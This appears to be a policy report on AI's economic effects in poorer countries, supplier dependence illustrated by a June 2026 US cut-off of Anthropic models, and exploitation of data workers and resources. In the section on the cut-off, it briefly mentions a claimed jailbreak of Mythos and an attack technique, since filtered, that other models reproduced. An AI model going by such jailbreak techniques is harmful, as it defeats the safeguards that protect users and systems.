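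How much money leaves countries that buy AI from abroad depends on competition among suppliers. The panel expects concentration in chips, cloud computing and frontier models to let suppliers charge high prices, which even firms outside the AI industry would have to pay. Open-weight models limit what model developers can charge, because customers can run one of these models instead and pay only for the computing. They do less to limit profits on chips, which still go mostly to Nvidia.

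Governments may also lose tax revenue. In the toy example, assume that wages make up $7 of every $10 the bank pays and that the outsourcing country taxes them at 20%. When the price of AI falls to $6, the country's revenue from those wages drops from $1.4 million to $420,000. The AI supplier may have no staff or office in the country, which makes its profits hard to tax there.

A poor country could keep almost all its jobs as AI spreads and still lose a noticeable part of its income tax. In some poor countries, informal workers, who often pay no income tax, make up more than 80% of the labour force. Research on Latin America by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that the workers most exposed to generative AI were urban, educated and formally employed, which means a government can tax their wages.

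### How large the effects might be

Schindler and colleagues estimate the gain for sub-Saharan Africa with a formula that other economists have used for the United States and Europe. For each sector of the economy, they multiply three numbers: the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of firms or workers who adopt it, and the cost saving on each task. They weight each sector by its size and add up the results:

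gain in productivity = sum over sectors of (size × exposure × adoption × saving)

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a low value for any of them lowers the result. Africa's exposure is low because so many people farm, and its adoption is below 10%. Under current conditions, the formula gives Africa a productivity gain of 0.2% over ten years, compared with about 1% for Europe. An IMF article republished by IPS (2026) describes Africa's gain as "little more than a rounding error". Extra investment would roughly double the effect on African GDP, to 0.4%.

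With better policies, the productivity gain rises to 2.1% and the GDP gain to 4.0%. Faster adoption adds 0.8 percentage points, higher farm productivity another 0.8, and the spread of AI to other sectors 0.3. Adoption would have to reach about 40%, which is above the current US rate on Microsoft's measure. The farm productivity gain depends on farmers getting much better advice, since AI cannot do much of the physical work.

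On these numbers, Africa would fall behind Europe by less than one percentage point of productivity over a decade in the bad case, and catch up by about as much in the good one. Either change is tiny compared with the existing income gap. The formula also omits effects between sectors, such as workers moving into industries where productivity grows slowly. Schindler and colleagues consider these effects limited and cite a separate estimate of about minus 0.1 percentage points a year. Over ten years that would come to about one point, which is modest compared with a gain of 4% but would more than cancel a gain of 0.4%.

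The formula also leaves out lost outsourcing contracts and profits paid abroad. Cerutti and others (2025), whom Schindler and colleagues cite, instead model the whole world economy. They find that growth gains in advanced economies could be more than double those in less-developed regions unless poor countries become much better prepared for AI.

All of this assumes that AI has a moderate effect, but economists disagree widely about how large the effect will be. The panel cites forecasts for the next decade that range from a productivity gain of under 1% to a GDP gain of 5 to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from 60% towards zero. A country whose main asset is its workforce would then have little to sell. The fear of a great divergence depends much more on such scenarios than on the IMF's formula.

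The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is far more hopeful. It says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions. For income, this is very ambitious. An economy growing at 1% a year becomes 2.7 times as large in a century, and doing that in ten years would take growth of more than 10% a year. The IMF's good case adds less than half a percentage point. The World Bank's claim is more plausible for particular services, such as getting a diagnosis to every village, than for whole economies.

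Some other optimistic figures are inconsistent. Brookings repeats an estimate that AI could generate $1.2 trillion for Africa's economy by 2030, "about 6% of its GDP". Africa's annual output is only around $3 trillion, and $1.2 trillion is about 40% of that, so the two figures can't both describe a single year.

### The case for catching up

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. Rich countries paid most of the cost of inventing the technology, which latecomers can use for very little money.

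Poor countries may also gain more from each use. In a rich city an AI medical adviser competes with a trained doctor, while in a remote village the alternative may be nobody. Schindler and colleagues describe several encouraging trials:

- In Kenya, AI support for clinic staff cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 patient visits.
- In Nigerian secondary schools, six weeks of tutoring with a chatbot produced gains equivalent to roughly two years of schooling.
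- Farmers who received AI advice by text message had yields 16.6% higher and farm incomes 23% higher than a matched comparison group.

The farming result covers one season, and matching is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because keen farmers may differ from their neighbours in ways researchers can't see. Learning gains can also fade, and cheap access helps only if the tool is well designed. The United Nations panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved performance in maths practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse when tested later. A version that gave guided hints raised practice performance by 127% and reduced the later harm.

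Supporters of the optimistic view often point to leapfrogging, in which a country skips an older technology and goes straight to a newer one. Much of Africa never built a full landline network and adopted mobile phones instead. Kenya's M-Pesa and similar services then let millions of people send and save money without a bank. By the end of 2024, Africa had about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered mobile money accounts.

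AI can spread through mobile phones. Darli, a farming assistant from the company Farmerline, supports 27 languages, 20 of them African. AI can let a country skip some of the decades needed to train enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers. But it doesn't replace the power grid or the internet the way mobile phones replaced landlines. A factory or bank that wants to reorganise its work around AI still needs steady power, and electricity has spread much more slowly through Africa than phones have.

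### Which evidence would settle it

Export data from the outsourcing countries would be the most useful early evidence. If the Philippines' earnings from services keep growing while employment falls, its companies have probably adopted AI and kept their customers. If both fall while those customers still handle as many calls, the work has probably moved to AI run in other countries. Growth in both would suggest that demand is rising fast enough to make up for automation.

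Adoption figures for the poorest countries need to distinguish regular use at work from occasional chats. If the divergence account is right, firms in rich countries will pull ahead in productivity even if chatbot use evens out. The catch-up account predicts that gains like those in Kenya's clinics and among the farmers will last when pilot projects expand to whole countries. National crop yields, independent school tests and patient outcomes would show whether the gains last.

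Comparing what firms pay abroad for AI services with what those firms save would show who gets the profits. The panel argues that to measure such effects, national statistics offices need to be updated and to get more data from AI developers. Even with good data, a clear answer may take years, because under the J-curve early results are expected to be weak whether or not large gains follow.

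## How dependence lets suppliers cut off access

A country that succeeds in adopting AI takes on a new risk. Once its hospitals, banks and ministries rely on a foreign service, the supplier or its home government can do serious harm by cutting off access.

### Hubs in a network

Political scientists call using such dependence to coerce others "weaponized interdependence". Farrell and Newman (2019) explain it in *Weaponised interdependence* through the structure of global networks, many of which have a few hubs with far more connections than anyone else. If most banks send payment instructions through one messaging service, a new bank will join it too, which makes the service even harder to avoid. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with authority over a hub can put it to other uses.

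A state that controls a hub can use that control in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which is called the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it (the "chokepoint effect").

To cut others off from a network, a state needs a hub on its soil, legal authority over the company that runs the hub, and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor others through the financial messaging system and exclude them from it. On the internet, Washington could make American companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for making them cut off whole countries.

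AI models sold through an API are also hubs, but they lock customers in less than payment networks do. A bank cannot leave a payment network unless the banks it deals with leave too, whereas a hospital can change its AI supplier on its own. But the cost of frontier training leaves customers few suppliers to choose from, and the best are mostly American. Those suppliers also have access to a lot of customer data. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be retained for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In June 2026, the US government found that export-control law gave it the power to cut off access to AI models, a power it had lacked over the internet.

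### One hospital service, layer by layer

A public hospital in Kenya might use AI to draft discharge letters and flag urgent X-rays. The software might run on an American model that an American cloud company hosts in a data centre near Nairobi. Suppliers could withdraw each layer of this service, but they could withdraw some layers faster than others.

| Layer | Who could withdraw it | On what legal basis | How fast | Fallback |
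|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US government, by refusing licences for new ones | Export-control law | Years, since installed chips keep working | Use old chips for longer, or buy Chinese ones |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the Kenyan government | Contract, Kenyan law, the operator's home law | Days to months | Another site |
| Cloud | The cloud company or its home government | Contract, sanctions, export-control law | Hours to days | A local server with copies of the data and software |
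| Model | The developer or its home government | Contract, export-control law | Hours | Another company's model, or an open-weight one |
| Updates | The chip, cloud or model company | Contract, sanctions, export-control law | Little fails at first, but faults build up over months | Local engineers, and open software |

A cloud supplier has already cut off a company in a country outside the AI race. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. An American supplier cut off an Indian customer because of European law, so customers can't always judge the risk of losing access by checking only the laws of the supplier's home country.

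The model is the easiest layer to withdraw and, in principle, the easiest to replace. But a different model may answer the same request differently, so a hospital would have to check it on real cases before trusting it with X-rays. Bringing an untested fallback into use could take weeks. A second American model would protect the hospital against the failure of one company, but not against an order that covered several.

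*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions and carry them out. Kenya has legal authority over a data center near Nairobi, but it has much less operational control if the people and software that manage the cloud are in Seattle.

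### A local building under foreign law

Many governments want data centres on their own soil because they expect to control what is there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who runs such sites. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, starting with the AI search tool Perplexity, and reviewed every record by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing or planned data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds in 123 countries outside the United States.

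The researchers recorded who operated each project, meaning who ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few owners disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity. Investment across the projects totaled $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
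| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these include many of the biggest. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about three-quarters of the investment. The paper also says that foreign companies run projects representing about 53% of all the investment, but this counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Without them, the figure is about 49%.

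The operator's nationality matters because international law gives governments more than one basis for claiming authority. Kenya can regulate a data centre in Kenya under the territorial principle, but if an American company runs it, the United States can also regulate that company under the nationality principle, which applies wherever the company works. The two governments' orders may conflict. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data to the government even if they store it abroad.

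Richardson and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They take an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which comes to 76%. For AI data centres, the total is 80%. Both results are rough. The 54% comes from a count of very large data centres, where American cloud companies are bound to feature heavily, and the sample includes projects that may never be finished. The researchers also had little information about China, which probably inflates the American share.

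Even with a legal claim, the United States may not be able to enforce an order in Kenya. That depends on how far the company cooperates, what the two governments have agreed and how Kenya responds. Kenya could order local staff to keep the site running, or even seize it. It would then have the chips, but might not have the cloud software and support that made them useful to the hospital.

The study counts both companies that run a building and companies that sell cloud services from it as operators, which obscures some of these differences. A building manager can cut the power, while a cloud company can close one customer's account from another continent. Even a fully local operator would not remove the dependence on American chip designs, which were used in every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify.

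### From controlling chips to controlling models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost without limit. About 120 other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, although trusted data-centre companies could apply for more. The rule barred about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, from buying the chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published open weights.

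The middle tier included India, Brazil, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and some members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said this was partly because the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The separate controls on chips for China stayed in place.

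The withdrawal removed the caps, but it also removed the only published scheme setting out each country's level of access. The next time the US government restricted frontier AI, it applied the same restrictions to allies and rivals.

### Nineteen days in June 2026

Access to Anthropic's strongest models was already uneven by then. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to the public because an attacker could use the same skill to break into computer systems. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) reports that the programme admitted only American participants at first, which frustrated foreign diplomats. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the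 Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks would soon get access.

Other Europeans had to wait for access. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems their banks used every day. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Bitcoin World, citing the *Financial Times*, names fourteen of those countries. Eight are European, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None of the fourteen is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

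On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by late that night it had announced it was cutting off all customers.

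An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get round its safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers about Fable. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* gives two rival explanations. Anthropic may have shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, or the order may have been part of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses. Under any of these explanations, most of the customers who lost the service had done nothing to provoke the order.

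Allied leaders responded within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports. At the G7 summit in France, India's prime minister called for broad access to American models, and Britain asked for an exemption. Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but this did not secure access for Britain.

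The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) cites a source who put their number at more than 100. Newsday reports that on the same day OpenAI said it would, at the administration's request, temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. A hospital that had planned to switch from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's would have been unable to use that one either, although older models from both companies remained available.

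The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access, so foreign partners still could not use it after the formal export controls ended.

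### Who has access now

By late November 2026, foreign customers could again buy the Fable models, which have safeguards against dangerous uses. Access to Mythos had widened but still required approval. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after Anthropic agreed to give it access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also reports that ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

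Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Cybersecurity teams and life scientists can use the latest version, Mythos 5.2, if they apply and pass Anthropic's vetting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* does not list eligible countries, so a Kenyan hospital's security team can apply but cannot know in advance whether its nationality will count against it.

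### China's draft controls

Countries that turn to Chinese suppliers may also face licensing rules. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Under the draft, the Kenyan hospital could keep using a model hosted in China, but a Chinese company might need permission to install the same model in Nairobi.

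The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A government that relies on future Chinese open-weight models therefore also depends partly on Beijing's export policy.

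### How much an outside state should worry

Suppliers have a commercial reason not to cut customers off, because customers who distrust them may look for alternatives. Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, recalls that foreign customers did this after Edward Snowden's leaks that year revealed how American intelligence collected data from internet companies. He says the distrust lasted for years. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

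So far the cost to Anthropic looks small. DW put its revenue at nearly $47 billion a year in mid-June, and by August the annualised figure had passed $65 billion. Revenue might have grown faster without the cut-off, and governments take years to change suppliers, so this is weak evidence about the long run. Still, it suggests that fear of losing customers won't reliably stop a government from cutting off access when it thinks its security is at stake. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider.

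The leading AI powers also depend on other countries. Kerry argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that export controls on frontier AI need help from the allies that hold parts of the chip supply chain. Farrell says in *The Weaponized World Economy* that other powers can now use their own chokepoints against the United States.

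This lets a few countries retaliate, but only slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing chip factories would keep running for some time, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable in an evening. Kenya has no comparable chokepoint. Retaliation could also make everyone less secure. In November 2026, Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan warned that the search for economic security would end in "geopolitical calamity".

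The best defence of cut-offs is that some capabilities are too dangerous to sell freely. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos before the government stepped in, and it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. A model that can find serious flaws in the software behind banks and power grids plausibly warrants such limits.

The June order was a poor example of this. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but if the results are right, the order cut off foreign users without keeping the technique from attackers. Keeping such models from foreign defenders can also leave their systems exposed to flaws that others already know how to find.

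*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) goes further and argues that export controls suit chips, which are heavy and come from a few factories, but not AI models, which anyone can send across a border as a file. But people can only send a model this way if its weights are public or stolen. Export controls can still block access to a model that stays on its owner's machines, as they did when the order cut off Fable's foreign users within hours.

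Open weights therefore protect against this kind of order. Leicht considers Chinese open models an attractive backup for some uses, though Froman notes that they are a step behind the frontier and carry their own risks. A hospital that had downloaded one of these models before 12 June could have kept using it throughout.

The hospital would still need machines to run the model. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A smaller model on a single graphics card could probably draft discharge letters, but the hospital would need to test it carefully before using it on X-rays. The chips would eventually wear out, and without updates, security flaws would build up in the software and the model's medical knowledge would go out of date.

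Most hospitals would probably do best to buy the better foreign service and keep a tested open-weight model ready on local machines. With that backup, doctors would have had a somewhat worse assistant for nineteen days in a cut-off like the one in June. A ban on new chips that lasted several years would be much harder to cope with.

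## Data, labour, minerals and the charge of exploitation

A Kenyan hospital that rents an American AI model may be paying for something Kenyan workers helped to make. Campaigners see this as part of a pattern in which poorer countries supply the AI industry with labour, data, minerals, land and power at low prices, bear much of the harm involved, and then buy back the finished product. In July 2026 two networks of civil society groups from developing countries took this charge to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, quotes their claim that Southern communities provide "the scaffolding for the AI economy and society". CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* describes the complaint as a lack of "proportional benefits", which leaves open what share would be fair.

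### How a deal can help both sides and still be unfair

Suppose a worker's image labelling is worth $10 an hour to an AI company, and the worker's best alternative job pays $1 an hour. Any wage between $1 and $10 leaves both better off. If the worker accepts $1.10, the company keeps $8.90 of the $9 gain. The worker has benefited and agreed to the deal, but may still have a complaint about the split.

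Philosophers disagree about what makes a split of the gains unfair. Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), compares the actual price with the one that well-informed people would reach in a competitive market. By this test, a wage is unfair if a single employer dominates the market or hides what the job involves, but not just because it is low. With thousands of applicants, a competitive wage could be close to $1. Ruth Sample's *Exploitation* (2003) gives more weight to what people need for a decent life, which supports a living wage. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation depends on an earlier injustice that left the weaker side with worse options, so colonial history can affect whether a wage agreed today is exploitative.

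Defenders of low-wage factories, such as the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, ask how a company that hires poor people on low pay can behave worse than one that ignores them. One answer is that companies have no duty to hire anyone but owe fair terms to the people they do hire. Minimum wage laws work on this principle. The question still matters in practice, because a company that has to pay more may move the work elsewhere.

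### Data workers and moderators

Models learn partly from examples that people have labelled. Data workers outline pedestrians in photographs, rank a chatbot's answers or mark passages of text as violent. Content moderators do related work for social media companies, deciding which posts to remove. Technology companies often buy both services from outsourcing firms. The best-documented is Sama, an American firm with large offices in Nairobi, whose clients included Meta and OpenAI.

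In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11 to 16% of that rate. Sama replied that its fee also covered buildings, managers and benefits, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. Sama's own profit may have been small. OpenAI probably gained more, since it needed the labels to make its chatbot fit to sell.

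Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, scores such firms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Sama scored zero in its first assessment, in 2023, and five after promising 24 changes. In 2025 it scored three, when Fairwork could not confirm that it had kept seven of those promises. Its lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, or about $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week. That was nearly twice the legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi, but below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs to live on. People who had worked there for several years still had no permanent contracts.

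Sama did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey its staff. The researchers interviewed 32 people who worked there, recruited partly through a public call that may have attracted the unhappiest workers. Fairwork also withholds a point whenever evidence is missing, so a low score does not prove bad treatment.

The strongest objection to the charge is that these jobs often pay better than the alternatives. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama defended itself by saying it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Moderators quoted in ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* said they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for reviewing horrific content eight hours a day. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, said that paying much more would "distort local labor markets",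 according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. High wages might draw nurses and teachers out of their jobs, but that doesn't explain why the client, rather than the worker, should keep the difference.

The moderators' case depends less on their wages than on their lawyers' claims that job advertisements gave no warning of what the work involved and that the employer provided too little psychological care. If the first claim is true, the deal fails even Wertheimer's fairly permissive test, because the workers did not know what they were agreeing to do.

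Kenyan courts have been considering such claims since May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama. More moderators sued after Meta closed its Nairobi moderation hub in January 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company based in America and Ireland. Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that judges rejected this argument, partly because Meta earns advertising revenue in Kenya. One judge also held, at a preliminary stage, that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in its software. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go ahead.

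In April 2026, the court hearing the combined cases, which include 187 moderators dismissed from the hub, ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to face cross-examination. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. These rulings did not decide whether the companies broke the law. Another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

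Meanwhile, many of the jobs have gone. Meta ended a large contract with Sama in April 2026, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, mostly of AI trainers (HapaKenya, 2026). Some of Sama's data workers had earlier revealed that they were seeing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* reports that a Kenyan workers' organisation blamed the layoffs on these disclosures, an accusation Meta had not directly addressed. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that Sama was winding down. Moderators who win in court may recover little from a firm in liquidation, so the rulings on Meta's own responsibility now matter more.

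Some of Meta's moderation had by then moved to Ghana. In 2025 the *Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that moderators in Accra were paid about £64 a month before bonuses. The move supports Zwolinski's worry that better terms can lead to job losses. It also shows that a single country has little bargaining power when the client can easily move the work elsewhere.

Kenya is one of several examples. In *How the AI industry profits from catastrophe* (2022), the journalists Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández described how labelling platforms recruited Venezuelans during their country's economic collapse. By mid-2018 Venezuelans made up an estimated three-quarters of the workers on two of these platforms. In 2023 the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said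 the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their payments, and withholding agreed pay is unfair by any of the philosophers' tests.

### Records and languages taken without consent

OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including almost 1,400 hours in Māori. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had collected about 300 hours of recordings from volunteers to build its own recogniser, and had refused to give them to large technology companies. Its staff objected that outsiders were preparing to sell the language back to people whose grandparents had been beaten at school for speaking it.

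Mining uses up a deposit, but Māori speakers still have their language after their speech is copied, and some may find Whisper useful. However, they lost the chance to set terms, because a company that already has the recordings has little reason to negotiate. Keeping a language out of training data, though, will probably make models worse at it.

Health records are harder to collect without a government's help. In December 2025 Kenya signed a health agreement with the United States worth about $2.5 billion, of which Washington promised $1.6 billion. Within days Kenya's High Court suspended the parts on sharing medical data, after a consumer group challenged them on privacy grounds. The agreement was about public health, not AI, but similar records can train diagnostic models. A country that relies on foreign money for its clinics would find it hard to refuse to share them. Rich countries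 have had similar disputes. In 2017 Britain's data regulator found that a London hospital had broken the law by giving 1.6 million patients' records to Google's DeepMind.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a map by the African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io traces data and knowledge from 39 African countries to subcontractors, mostly in the Emirates, North America and Europe, and on to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. The map doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether anyone received a fair share.

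### Congolese cobalt

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. Most of it leaves the country as a partly processed powder, which Chinese refineries turn into battery material. Foreign companies, led by China's CMOC and Swiss-based Glencore, own the largest mines. Under the 2018 mining code, the state takes a 10% royalty on cobalt and a 10% stake in new mining companies, in addition to ordinary taxes.

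Cobalt accounts for little of the price of a finished device. A phone battery contains perhaps 10 grams, worth 50 cents at $50 a kilogram, so Congo's royalty is at most five cents. Most of the device's value comes from refining, manufacture and design, which happen elsewhere. Mining also harms local people. In 2023, Amnesty International and a Congolese group documented forced evictions near Kolwezi, and some miners, including children, still dig by hand.

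AI accounts for only a small part of this trade. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, while data centres use some in backup batteries and traces in their electronics. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres' needs in 2030 would equal about 2% of current world demand for copper and 11% for gallium. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium.

Campaigners can fairly reply that AI companies belong to an electronics industry that has bought minerals on these terms for decades, and that AI will add to demand. But these points support reforming the whole cobalt trade, and the case for reform would be almost as strong without AI.

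### Water, power and land for foreign data centres

In 2020 Chile's environmental authorities approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that could draw up to 169 litres of water a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. The region had already had a decade of drought, and residents campaigned against the project. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to consider the effects of climate change on the local water supply. That September, Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

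Google had planned the site before the chatbot boom, so the dispute was not only about AI. It still shows how such a site can burden residents, who share their water with a building that serves customers across a continent and employs few people once it is running. Air cooling saves water but generally uses more electricity, which is also scarce in many poorer countries. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's AI strategy lists the threat to water supplies among the environmental risks.

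Data centres can also cause conflict over land. In north-eastern Brazil, the Anacé people have opposed a data centre planned for TikTok, saying that no one properly consulted them about building on land they claim. A host country may gain tax revenue, new power lines and faster online services. Governments sometimes give up some of that revenue to attract investors, as Brazil did in 2025 when it offered to suspend federal taxes on data-centre equipment.

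### What theories of colonialism add

Poor countries were complaining long before AI that they sold cheap raw materials and bought expensive manufactured goods. Several scholars argue that this complaint about trade covers only part of the problem.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the taking of data from everyday life "data colonialism". They argue that companies treat human experience as free for the taking, as colonial powers treated land. On this view, the wrong happens before any sale, so a better price would not put it right. Critics object that colonialism involved mass killing and forced labour, which data collection usually doesn't. Couldry and Mejias answer that they are comparing the economic functions of the two, not their violence. A bigger difficulty is that their theory applies to people in California as well as Kenya, so it does little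 to explain why poorer countries get worse terms.

Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) focuses more on the finished product. It argues that foreign companies bring systems built on Western assumptions to African problems, present this as help and crowd out local alternatives. Birhane asks who decided that lending needed an imported credit-scoring system and what makes a borrower trustworthy. These questions would remain even if the system were cheap, though a trade economist might then count it as a gain for the buyer.

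*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, draws on "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. It connects practices that a trade complaint would treat separately, including underpaid data work, rules written by rich states, and the testing of risky systems where legal protection is weak. For the last of these, it cites Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya as well as in the West. Unlike the other two theories, this one makes a testable prediction, that companies will take their biggest risks where the law is weakest.

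The word "colonial" can also be misleading, because Chinese companies now dominate Congo's cobalt industry although China never ruled the country. Colonial history helps explain why Congo has so few other options, but not who benefits from that today.

### The argument that governments agreed

Local governments signed or approved many of these arrangements, often eagerly. Kenya's president has promised a million jobs in outsourcing and related services. The World Bank puts youth unemployment there at 11.9%. An elected government may reasonably prefer imperfect jobs to none.

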